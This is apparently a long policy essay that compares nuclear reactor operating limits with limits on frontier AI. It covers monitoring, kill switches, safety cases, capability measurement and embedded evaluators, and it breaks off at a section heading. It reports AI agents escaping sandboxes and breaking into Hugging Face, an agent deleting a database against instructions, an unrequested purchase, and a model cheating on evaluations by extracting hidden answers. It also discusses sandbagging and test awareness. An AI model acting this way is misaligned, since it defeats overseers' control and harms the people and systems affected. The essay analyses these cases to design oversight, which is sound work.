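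Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) later confirmed that the company had held the model back to meet its safety standards. The reported reason was how the model tended to behave, which the framework's cyber thresholds do not cover because they concern what a model can do. If OpenAI had tracked only capability, it would have had no ground for stopping, since it had already released a model at the Critical level.

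### Who may have access

A developer can give some users access to a dangerous capability and withhold it from others. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey of developers' practice, groups access control with monitoring as a deployment safeguard, separate from training the model to refuse.

OpenAI restricted advanced cyber work in Astra's general release. It allowed a small group of testers to do that work first, with wider access planned for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The model refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. In November, the company released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers in a more permissive tier called Daybreak Red. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the model had helped OpenAI develop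 exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI reported 304 critical findings to the kernel's maintainers, with proposed fixes.

The argument for tiered access is that attackers and defenders use the same ability to find flaws, so refusing everyone would leave defenders without it. The arrangement can also disrupt ordinary users' work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse or unauthorised behaviour and interrupt it, including long tasks unrelated to security. Users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but in software connected directly to the model, the task stops.

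An access limit also works only while the developer controls the model. If somebody stole the weights or the developer published them, the tiers would not restrict anyone who had a copy.

### Tools, permissions and running time

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive and other dangerous behaviour, argue that policymakers cannot yet base limits for loss of control on capabilities. They find that researchers do not agree on three things a capability threshold requires: which abilities and tendencies a system would need to escape human control, what smaller abilities make those up, and at what level they become dangerous. The Playbook therefore focuses on conditions around the model, which an operator can decide.

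Deployment context is the intended use and the surroundings in which the system works. Stix and colleagues recommend that the operator first decide whether the context is high-stakes, such as critical infrastructure, military systems or AI research, and whether a failure could spread through connected systems. They say the operator should then forgo some deployments. Affordances are the resources and opportunities the system has for affecting the world, such as an email account or a connection to a database. Permissions are its authorisations to use them. For example, an agent might have an email account but permission only to draft messages, which a person then sends.

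For each affordance, the operator asks whether the task needs it, lists every action it allows, and then uses permissions to rule out as many harmful actions as possible. Permissions follow the principle of least privilege, long established in computer security, which gives a program only the authority its task requires. Stix and colleagues warn that advanced systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more.

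The Playbook describes an AI system that deleted an entire database after its user had told it not to modify the code. The agent's permissions should have enforced that limit, since read-only access would have protected the data even if the agent disobeyed. In another case, an OpenAI agent bought something when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues do not count either event as a loss of control, since the harm was small and easy to contain, but the same remedy of restricting permissions applies to larger events.

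Permissions are easier to write into an enforceable rule than capabilities, because an inspector can read a list of permissions. But a system may have access that isn't on the list. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's models exploited a network configuration error during training and reached the live internet, which nobody had meant to allow. Limits therefore have to cover what the system can reach in practice, and somebody has to keep testing them. OpenAI tests its limits by having teams of its strongest models try to get out.

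Running time also matters. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Staff who used it encountered failures that the company's earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, then restored it in limited form with monitoring that covered each task from start to finish.

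Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of taking a seriously unwanted action in each hour of work. Over 100 hours the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5 per cent.

If a thousand such agents work for one hour, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will fail. A useful limit would therefore apply to total agent-hours between reviews, because a cap on hours alone lets the operator run more agents, and a cap on agents alone lets each run longer. The 63 per cent figure assumes that agents fail independently, which may not be true if they can communicate. That is a reason to limit communication too.

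### Safeguards that must be working

Much of OpenAI's present system dates from an incident in July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation with reduced safeguards, its agents got past the restrictions separating them from the internet, set up unauthorised communication channels and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The dangerous activity took place within OpenAI's own research programme, before any release. Britain's AI Security Institute also warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development itself and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. The institute wants to help write best practice rather than impose requirements.

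By late 2026 OpenAI had described several safeguards that resemble LCOs, each with some response if the safeguard fails or its alarm sounds.

| What must be working | OpenAI's stated practice | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | covers all frontier reinforcement learning runs, evaluations and internal use of Codex | a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time |
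| Isolation | frontier training has no live internet access | work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet |
| Means of stopping | a central service cuts off a job's model output within 35 seconds | if the service fails, it blocks all requests to the models until it recovers |
| Safety case | every research job that uses agents needs an approved one | if a new problem may invalidate it, staff begin a plan to pause the affected runs |

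The information on monitoring coverage comes from Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The information on the automatic stop on reaching the internet comes from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

The stopping service, Control Room, gives every research job an identifier. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that each time a job asks a model for output, the computers running the model check whether the job is still authorised. If staff or a monitor have withdrawn authorisation, the job gets no more output, even if its own program keeps running. The 35-second delay arises because those computers briefly store recent authorisations instead of fetching a new one for every request. OpenAI has published no independent test of the system or count of its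 uses.

If Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, models stop answering. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, a Russian news report, adds that this arrangement already covered frontier research and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. The company also checks continually for models running outside the system, because Control Room could not stop them.

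The comparison with reactors is weaker for monitoring. A reactor has parallel channels that all measure the same thing, while OpenAI's monitoring works in successive stages. Probes first check the model's internal activity for suspicious patterns, other models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and automated investigators read the full record and decide whether to call a person. If the first stage misses something, the later ones may never look at it. An LCO for such a system would therefore have to treat the loss of one stage as more serious than the loss of one pressure channel, and allow less time for repair.

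Staff must also be able to act in time. When OpenAI replayed the July events through its expanded monitoring, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In the September internet incident, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Adding 35 seconds for the stop brings the total to nearly 19 minutes, not counting the reviewer's time to decide. A thousand agents could do about 310 hours of work in that time. The same response time gives less protection if agents become faster or an operator runs more of them. A regulator could use the response time to set a limit on the number of agents.

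Published accounts disagree about one of the most important values, the 30-minute limit in OpenAI's alert process. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI halts a process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the system should issue the alert within 30 minutes. eWeek's version would give staff a deadline and require a halt if they can't meet it, while Infosecurity's covers only the speed of detection and leaves open what anyone must do next. A licence condition would have to specify whether the limit applies to issuing an alert or to ruling it out.

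These safeguards use resources that could go to research. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computation needed for the new monitoring at about 20 per cent. A company under pressure from competitors has a reason to reduce that computation. A binding minimum would remove the advantage of doing so, at least among companies under the same rule.

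### A safety case for each training run

A reactor's limits come from its safety analysis. The proposed equivalent for AI is a safety case, which other safety-critical industries have long used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development as well as deployment, and takes "safe enough" to mean that the system does not pose unacceptable risk. Anthropic's 2025 plans contained a narrower version, an affirmative case that the company had identified and reduced the risks from models pursuing the wrong goals.

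OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody predicted.

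The guidelines divide the technical argument into alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training aims to make the model less inclined to misbehave. Reinforcement learning can do the opposite by rewarding a model that finds a way to score well without doing the task. OpenAI would have AI agents and people search the training tasks for ways to cheat, and adjust the scoring so that cheating loses points. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* mentions two further conditions. Developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, with set thresholds that block progress. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because a model scored on its reasoning may learn to hide its intentions from the monitors that read it.

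To contain models, developers would strengthen the sandboxes and the infrastructure around them, attack both with partly trained versions of the model, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. Monitoring should catch as many known kinds of misbehaviour as possible, even if that means more false alarms.

Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese financial news report, gives the fullest account of the approval procedure. After the training team writes its case, another employee writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case. They include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.

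Individual vetoes make it harder for a majority to override a well-founded worry. But everyone who holds a veto works for the company that wants the model. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. In its November account, OpenAI added a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release.

A good case is hard to write mainly because its layers may fail together. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model attempts something dangerous, a 10 per cent chance that the sandbox fails to hold it, and a 10 per cent chance that monitoring misses the escape. If these are independent, the chance of all three is 0.1 per cent. But if the flaw that lets the model out also always causes monitoring to miss the escape, the chance is 1 per cent. In July the agents exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure,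 so a case that just multiplied the figures for separate layers would deserve suspicion.

### Limits stated as probabilities of harm

A regulator could also limit the risk itself, for example by forbidding a developer to run a system that raises the expected number of catastrophic attacks by more than 0.05 a year. This comes closest to what the public cares about. It also takes safeguards into account, while a capability threshold treats equally capable models the same whether they are closely guarded or freely available.

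The trouble is in the inputs. If n is the number of serious attempts each year, s the share of attempts to which safeguards deny the model's help, and p₀ and p₁ the chances of success without and with that help, then

added attacks per year = n(1 − s)(p₁ − p₀).

If there are 20 attempts a year, safeguards stop 90 per cent of them, and the chance of success for the rest rises from 1 to 6 per cent, the result is 0.1 extra attacks a year, or one every ten years. These figures are invented, and real ones would be little better than guesses. If the number of attempts, the share that gets through and the increase in success could each be four times higher or lower, the result could be anywhere from one extra attack in 640 years to more than six a year, and nobody could tell whether the developer was complying with a limit of 0.05 a year.

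Developers mostly state their limits as capabilities, mainly because testers can find out in weeks, if imperfectly, whether a model can do something specific, such as write a working exploit for a hardened browser. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly uses probabilistic risk assessment to help decide which equipment needs a limiting condition for operation, but the specification states the operator's limit as a pressure, a number of working channels or a time.

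A capability threshold set this way depends on the estimates behind it. If the developer assumed that safeguards stop 90 per cent of attempts and later tests show 80 per cent, the risk at the same capability is twice the estimate. The developer would then have to lower the threshold or improve the safeguards, even though the model had not changed.

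## Measuring whether a limit is being met

An operator who must keep a quantity below a limit has to measure it, and every measurement contains some error. Nuclear engineers estimate the error in advance and place the protective setting far enough below the limit to allow for it. AI operators can use the same method, but the errors are much larger, and in some cases their size is unknown.

### Allowing for instrument error

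Technicians test a reactor's instruments at fixed intervals, partly to learn how far the readings drift between calibrations. The engineering society ISA (2000) explains in a recommended practice that an accident analysis establishes an analytical limit for each critical variable. This is the value at which the analysis assumes the automatic device will act. For a variable that is dangerous when high, the engineers then calculate

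setting = analytical limit − total uncertainty.

For one that is dangerous when low, they add the uncertainty instead.

Engineers usually combine independent errors as the square root of the sum of their squares, because such errors rarely all reach their worst in the same direction at once. They add any known, constant error in full. The figures in this example are invented to reproduce the 2,385 psig pressure trip. The analytical limit is 2,410 psig. The sensor may be wrong by 15 psi, drift may add 12 psi and calibration 9 psi, and the instrument always reads 4 psi low. The random errors combine to √(15² + 12² + 9²) ≈ 21 psi. Adding the constant 4 psi gives 25 psi, so the trip is set 25 psi below the limit, at 2,385 psig. Babcock & Wilcox's *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report* (2011) works through such a calculation for a small reactor called mPower.

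The engineers also have to decide what chance of error to accept. If errors follow a normal distribution, an allowance of 1.96 standard deviations leaves a 2.5 per cent chance that the true value is above the analytical limit when the device acts. An allowance of 1.645 leaves a 5 per cent chance. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, objected to a 2014 draft guide from the NRC because it appeared to allow only 2.5 per cent. In the invented example, the choice between the two allowances changes the setting by 3 to 4 psi.

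The allowance matters because instruments drift. In an older draft guide, the NRC warned that settings at working plants might let the plants run outside their specifications. Operators had to report such cases, and NRC's *Issue 3* records that the volume of reports led the agency to consider drift as a safety problem common to many plants. It adds that the reporting duty gave operators some incentive to reduce drift or allow for it.

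### The reactivity margin at Chernobyl

The RBMK reactors at Chernobyl had a limit on the operating reactivity margin, which the operators could not measure fast enough. The margin was the amount of neutron absorption the control rods still provided in the core, expressed as an equivalent number of rods. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the margin was normally 28 to 32 rods in steady operation. Below 26 the crew needed the chief engineer's authorisation to continue, and below 15 they had to shut down. The Soviet authorities added these rules after an accident at Leningrad in 1975.

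Staff at Chernobyl understood the rules as a way to control the distribution of power across the core, but the margin also affected whether the reactor could shut down safely. Each rod had a graphite section below its absorber. If most rods were fully withdrawn, inserting them together pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly increased the reaction there.

During a turbine test on 26 April 1986, the margin was down to about eight rods at 1:22:30 a.m., according to later calculations from recorded data reported by Nuclear Engineering International. The operators pressed the emergency shutdown button 70 seconds later. They would not have known the margin was that low, because the plant's computer took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it. Chernobyl NPP's *Reasons and scale of the accident* states that every other reactor parameter was within its authorised limits before the test,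 and that activating the emergency shutdown system directly triggered the accident.

IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, revised the agency's first report on the disaster. It criticised the lack of a convenient display of the margin and of any link between the margin and the automatic protection system. The crew therefore had to request the value, wait for it and act by hand. At a hypothetical loss of one rod a minute, an operator with a 15-minute delay would have to act at 30 rods, which was within the normal operating range, to avoid crossing 15. A slow measurement can thus use up the whole gap between normal operation and the limit.

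### A worked trigger for autonomous AI work

METR gives AI models software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50 per cent chance of completing. A model with a ten-hour horizon may take much less than ten hours to finish a task of that length.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a regulator sets a limit of 40 hours on this horizon. Horizons double every 4 months, the developer tests every 3 months, and tests show only half the ability that a determined user could obtain. The model may grow by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, before the next test. The trigger for action is then

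40 / (2^0.75 × 2) ≈ 12 hours.

The reactor formula subtracts the uncertainty and this one divides by it, because capability grows by multiplication. Taking logarithms turns the division back into subtraction. The trigger changes considerably with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Trigger (hours) |
|---|---|
| none | 11.9 |
| tests every month | 16.8 |
| tests every six months | 7.1 |
| results arrive a month after the test | 10.0 |
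| horizons double every three months | 10.0 |
| tests show a quarter of attainable ability | 5.9 |

Developers' commitments are at the slower end of this range. In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a developer to update its report on its most capable models at least every six months. In its first framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective computation, which also counts improvements in algorithms, and after every three months of fine-tuning. An advantage of tying the schedule to computation is that tests come sooner when training speeds up.

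### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

The calculation assumes that a test gives a usable number. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The estimate depends mainly on how METR scores these cheating attempts.

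| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| discard them | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| count them as successes | over 270 | not given |

Under the illustrative rule, GPT-5.6 Sol would be just below the 12-hour trigger by the standard method and far above the 40-hour limit by the other two. Even the standard estimate has an upper bound at the 40-hour limit. A developer that included this statistical error in the margin would have to divide the trigger by a further 3.5, lowering it to about 3.4 hours.

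Counting a cheating attempt as a failure makes sense if the question is what useful work a model can do, because a model that cheats hasn't shown it can do the task. But the same model might have solved the task honestly if cheating had been impossible, and finding an exploit is itself a dangerous ability. A rule that sets a time-horizon limit therefore has to specify how to score cheating before anyone runs the test.

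METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend. That judgement may well be right, but it is partly based on the developer's own data.

The supply of long tasks is also too small. After METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data on several of its most informative tasks. It had already warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If a test has ten tasks of the relevant length and a model completes five, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 19 to 81 per cent. More tasks would narrow the interval, but timing a skilled person on a single 40-hour task takes a working week.

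### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being evaluated, which would make the test an unreliable measure of whether it meets a limit. It could behave well only during the test, or deliberately perform badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

In mid-2025, Joe Needham and others asked models to tell test transcripts from transcripts of real use. In a random pair with one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Those models are now old, and although METR observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment in GPT-5.6 Sol, it gave no rate. There is no agreed way to convert such a rate into a margin, because recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does.

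METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious cheating and concealment, because a company that notices such behavior would probably also notice more serious misalignment. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. The same concern applies to GPT-6 Astra, which never tried to reach the forbidden targets in OpenAI's simulated tests. The improvement may be real, but the score alone can't establish that.

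Tests can also miss ability for ordinary reasons. A customer may give the model better tools or more time to reason than testers did, or divide up the work better. Safety training can make the model refuse a task it could do, so OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version as well as the final one. The factor of two in the worked trigger is an assumed allowance for everything testers still miss. A regulator would need to compare early tests with later performance repeatedly to replace it with a measurement.

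Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why examining only the finished model is inadequate: the model may be aware that it is being tested, serious risks can arise during internal use, and many of those risks depend on the company's procedures and monitoring. Apollo notes that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

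### A limit that may already have been passed

Anthropic's threshold on the speed of its own AI research is an example of a limit with little room between it and the measured value. Cotra (2026) gives two conditions for meeting the threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities must be improving, or be expected to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing research, not from other inputs such as more computation.

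According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything inside its AI development. If the date is wrong, the company would lack safeguards it had intended to have.

In its public August 2026 report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version was less certain. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but accepted that the true figure might exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's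 early-warning threshold.

METR carried out that review as part of a larger study, spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the study's main result, that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). The top of that interval is about 1.5 times the estimate, so an alarm set by the reactor method would allow for an error of that size and go off at a measured acceleration of about 1.4. Without that allowance, Anthropic could pass the threshold while the best estimate was still below it.

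People read the same evidence differently. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" it. The condition about causes is especially hard for outsiders to check, because METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present speed-up, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning.

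Asking employees doesn't settle the question either. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's earlier staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Staff using the best internal model later estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but that figure came from informal polls and interviews.

### Measuring training computation

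Training computation is easier to measure than ability because it leaves physical traces. An inspector can estimate it as

C = n × p × u × t,

where n is the number of chips, p their top speed, u the share of that speed they actually achieve and t the running time. Ten thousand H100s, each capable of about 10^15 FLOP per second, do about 1.0×10^25 FLOP in 30 days at 40 per cent utilisation. If the inspector knows only that utilisation was between 30 and 50 per cent, the range is 0.8 to 1.3×10^25. Under a cap of 10^25, an inspector who assumed 40 per cent would have to stop the run at an estimate of 0.8×10^25 to be sure it was within the cap.

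Electricity meters help locate a facility and estimate its size. Ten thousand AI chips and their cooling draw roughly 14 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But the meter does not show whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers. Traffic between chips gives some indication, since conventional training has to synchronise many of them. Reinforcement learning is harder to tell apart from serving customers, because much of its work is also generating answers.

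Data-centre operators could report how many chips each customer rents and for how long, but a company could still split a run among several providers or describe it falsely. Auditors would therefore compare the declared run with bills, logs and saved versions of the weights, and interview staff. They could also repeat a short stretch of training from one saved version and check that the result matches the next. These checks would expose a false account of a declared run but would not find an undeclared one.

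Chips could supply some of the evidence themselves. In a 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. The developer would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would check that the snapshots from a sample of chips matched those records. If a hidden run uses a fraction f of the registered chips and inspectors sample s of them at random, the chance of including at least one is

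1 − (1 − f)^s.

If inspectors sample 300 chips, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding a run that uses 1 per cent of the chip stock, but only a 26 per cent chance if it uses 0.1 per cent. This calculation assumes that the run is active when the chips save their snapshots and that nobody has tampered with them. It covers only registered chips.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
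|---|---|---|
| Power metering | large facilities and long periods of heavy use | the purpose of the work; small or scattered clusters |
| Data-centre reports | large customers and unusual rentals | false descriptions; runs split among providers |
| Audit of training records | a declared run larger than its owner claimed | runs with no records |
| Chip snapshots or logs | undeclared work on registered chips | unregistered chips; successful tampering |

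The most detailed recent plan, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and others (2025), combines six largely independent methods so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblower programmes. Baker's team believes states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but warns that developers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices. A count of registered hardware would also be incomplete from the start, because chips already sold are hard to track.

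A perfect count of the computation used would show only whether a developer had complied with a limit on it. Checking limits on what models can do, or on safeguards, also requires examining the models and how the developer handles them.

### Resident inspectors and embedded evaluators

The NRC stations resident inspectors, who are federal employees, at each operating nuclear power plant. NRC regulations require the operator to give them office space and immediate access equivalent to that of regular plant employees. Plant staff may not warn others that an inspector has arrived. The inspectors watch work as it happens, so they don't have to rely on evidence the operator selects.

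In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic announced its first outside team with employee-like access on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's risk-assessment teams have. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to resident examiners in large banks.

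Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all its safety evidence because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. METR can publish without approval, but Anthropic may redact information in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The biosecurity group SecureBio has a more limited role and needs approval to publish its findings.

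OpenAI's assessors arrived a month later with narrower assignments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations.

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether OpenAI would detect it. It set out the scope in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
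- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and plans a separate test of its monitoring.
- Transluce, which studies AI behaviour, will spend six weeks reviewing the company's alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

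Critics argue that this falls short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, its staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

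Under its publication terms, Apollo can't publish something it learned only from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, which is a useful protection. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and the work they will do, but concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's commitment.

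| | NRC resident inspector | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | the regulator | the company | the company |
| Access | equivalent to a plant employee's | close to that of risk-assessment staff, with stated exclusions | set separately for each assessment |
| Who controls publication | the regulator | METR, subject to narrow redactions | the assessors, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
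| Power to order a stop | through the regulator | none announced | none announced |

Commercial ties can also compromise an evaluator. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. The two companies already run a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

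METR's November study of Anthropic's research speed shows how much outsiders can learn from deep access. It began well before the embedded evaluators started and is separate from that scheme, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explains in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say that they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. A public regulator could examine the same evidence in confidence and act on it, so enforcement need not depend on what the company was willing to publish.

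## What must happen when a limit is exceeded, and who may permit a restart

An operating limit protects people only if someone has to act when a reading falls outside it. A reactor's specifications therefore set a required action and a deadline for each limit. Who may permit a restart depends on which kind of limit the plant exceeded.

### Restarting after a safety limit

If the coolant pressure in a running reactor exceeds its safety limit of 2,735 psig, the crew has one hour under the NRC's model specifications for Westinghouse plants to bring the pressure back within the limit and put the reactor in hot standby. In hot standby, the chain reaction has stopped but the coolant is still at 350°F or more. If the reactor was already shut down when the pressure rose, the crew has five minutes. The chain reaction has already stopped, so the crew only has to lower the pressure.

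The restart has no fixed date because the Code of Federal Regulations requires the NRC to authorise it. After a shutdown under a limiting condition for operation (LCO), by contrast, the operator decides on the restart. If the shutdown was for broken equipment, the operator may normally start up again once the equipment works and its tests are up to date. The operator may sometimes start up with the LCO still unmet, for example if a risk assessment finds this acceptable. Staff may also return a component to service solely to test it, because they could not otherwise show that a repair had worked.

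### One cooling train out of service, hour by hour

If a reactor's coolant pipe breaks, the emergency core cooling system pumps in water to keep the fuel from overheating. The system usually has two separate trains, each with its own pumps. *ECCS Operability With One or More Subsystem(s) Inoperable* describes what an earlier revision of the model specifications allows when a pump fails at full power. Components may be out of service for up to 72 hours as long as the working equipment can still deliver the full flow of one train. A low-pressure pump in one train and a high-pressure pump in the other may therefore be out at the same time.

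The clock starts when a senior licensed operator on shift determines that the plant does not meet the LCO. The table assumes that nobody repairs the pump. The times after hour 72 are the usual ones for Westinghouse plants.

| Hour | State of the plant |
|---|---|
| 0 | the clock starts; the reactor stays at power while staff work on the pump |
| 72 | the repair time runs out and the crew must shut down |
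| 78 | deadline for hot standby |
| 84 | deadline for hot shutdown, with the coolant between 200 and 350°F, where this LCO no longer applies |

If staff repair the pump at hour 50, the crew can drop the remaining actions. A second failure does not restart the 72-hour limit. If another pump fails at hour 60 and staff repair the first at hour 70, the deadline for repairing the second is hour 96. This adds 24 hours to the original 72, but is still earlier than 72 hours after the second failure. The rule limits how long an operator can run with a series of overlapping faults.

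If the failures leave less flow than one train provides, the plant has lost the cooling function and a default rule, LCO 3.0.3, applies. The crew must start to act within one hour and reach hot standby within 7 hours, hot shutdown within 13 and cold shutdown, at 200°F or below, within 37. The rule also applies when the crew has not completed a required action and the specifications give no further action for that case. It applies too when the specifications give no action for the situation, so an unforeseen combination of faults leads to a shutdown.

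Other LCOs call for different first steps. Under one, operators compare the core's measured reactivity with the value their analysis predicted. If the two differ by more than 1 per cent, the operator has seven days to re-examine the core design and the safety analysis, decide whether the reactor may keep running and set any restrictions. If this work isn't finished in time, the reactor must be in hot standby within another six hours. This LCO is probably the most useful model for AI, because it applies whenever the reactor departs from its predicted behaviour, even if no equipment has failed.

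One way to justify a completion time is to ask how likely an accident is while the equipment is missing. If the chance of needing emergency cooling were 1 in 1,000 a year, an invented figure, the chance in any 72 hours would be

0.001 × 72 / 8,760 ≈ 8 in a million.

A shutdown also carries some risk, so a short repair at power may be the safer choice.

### When following the limits would do harm

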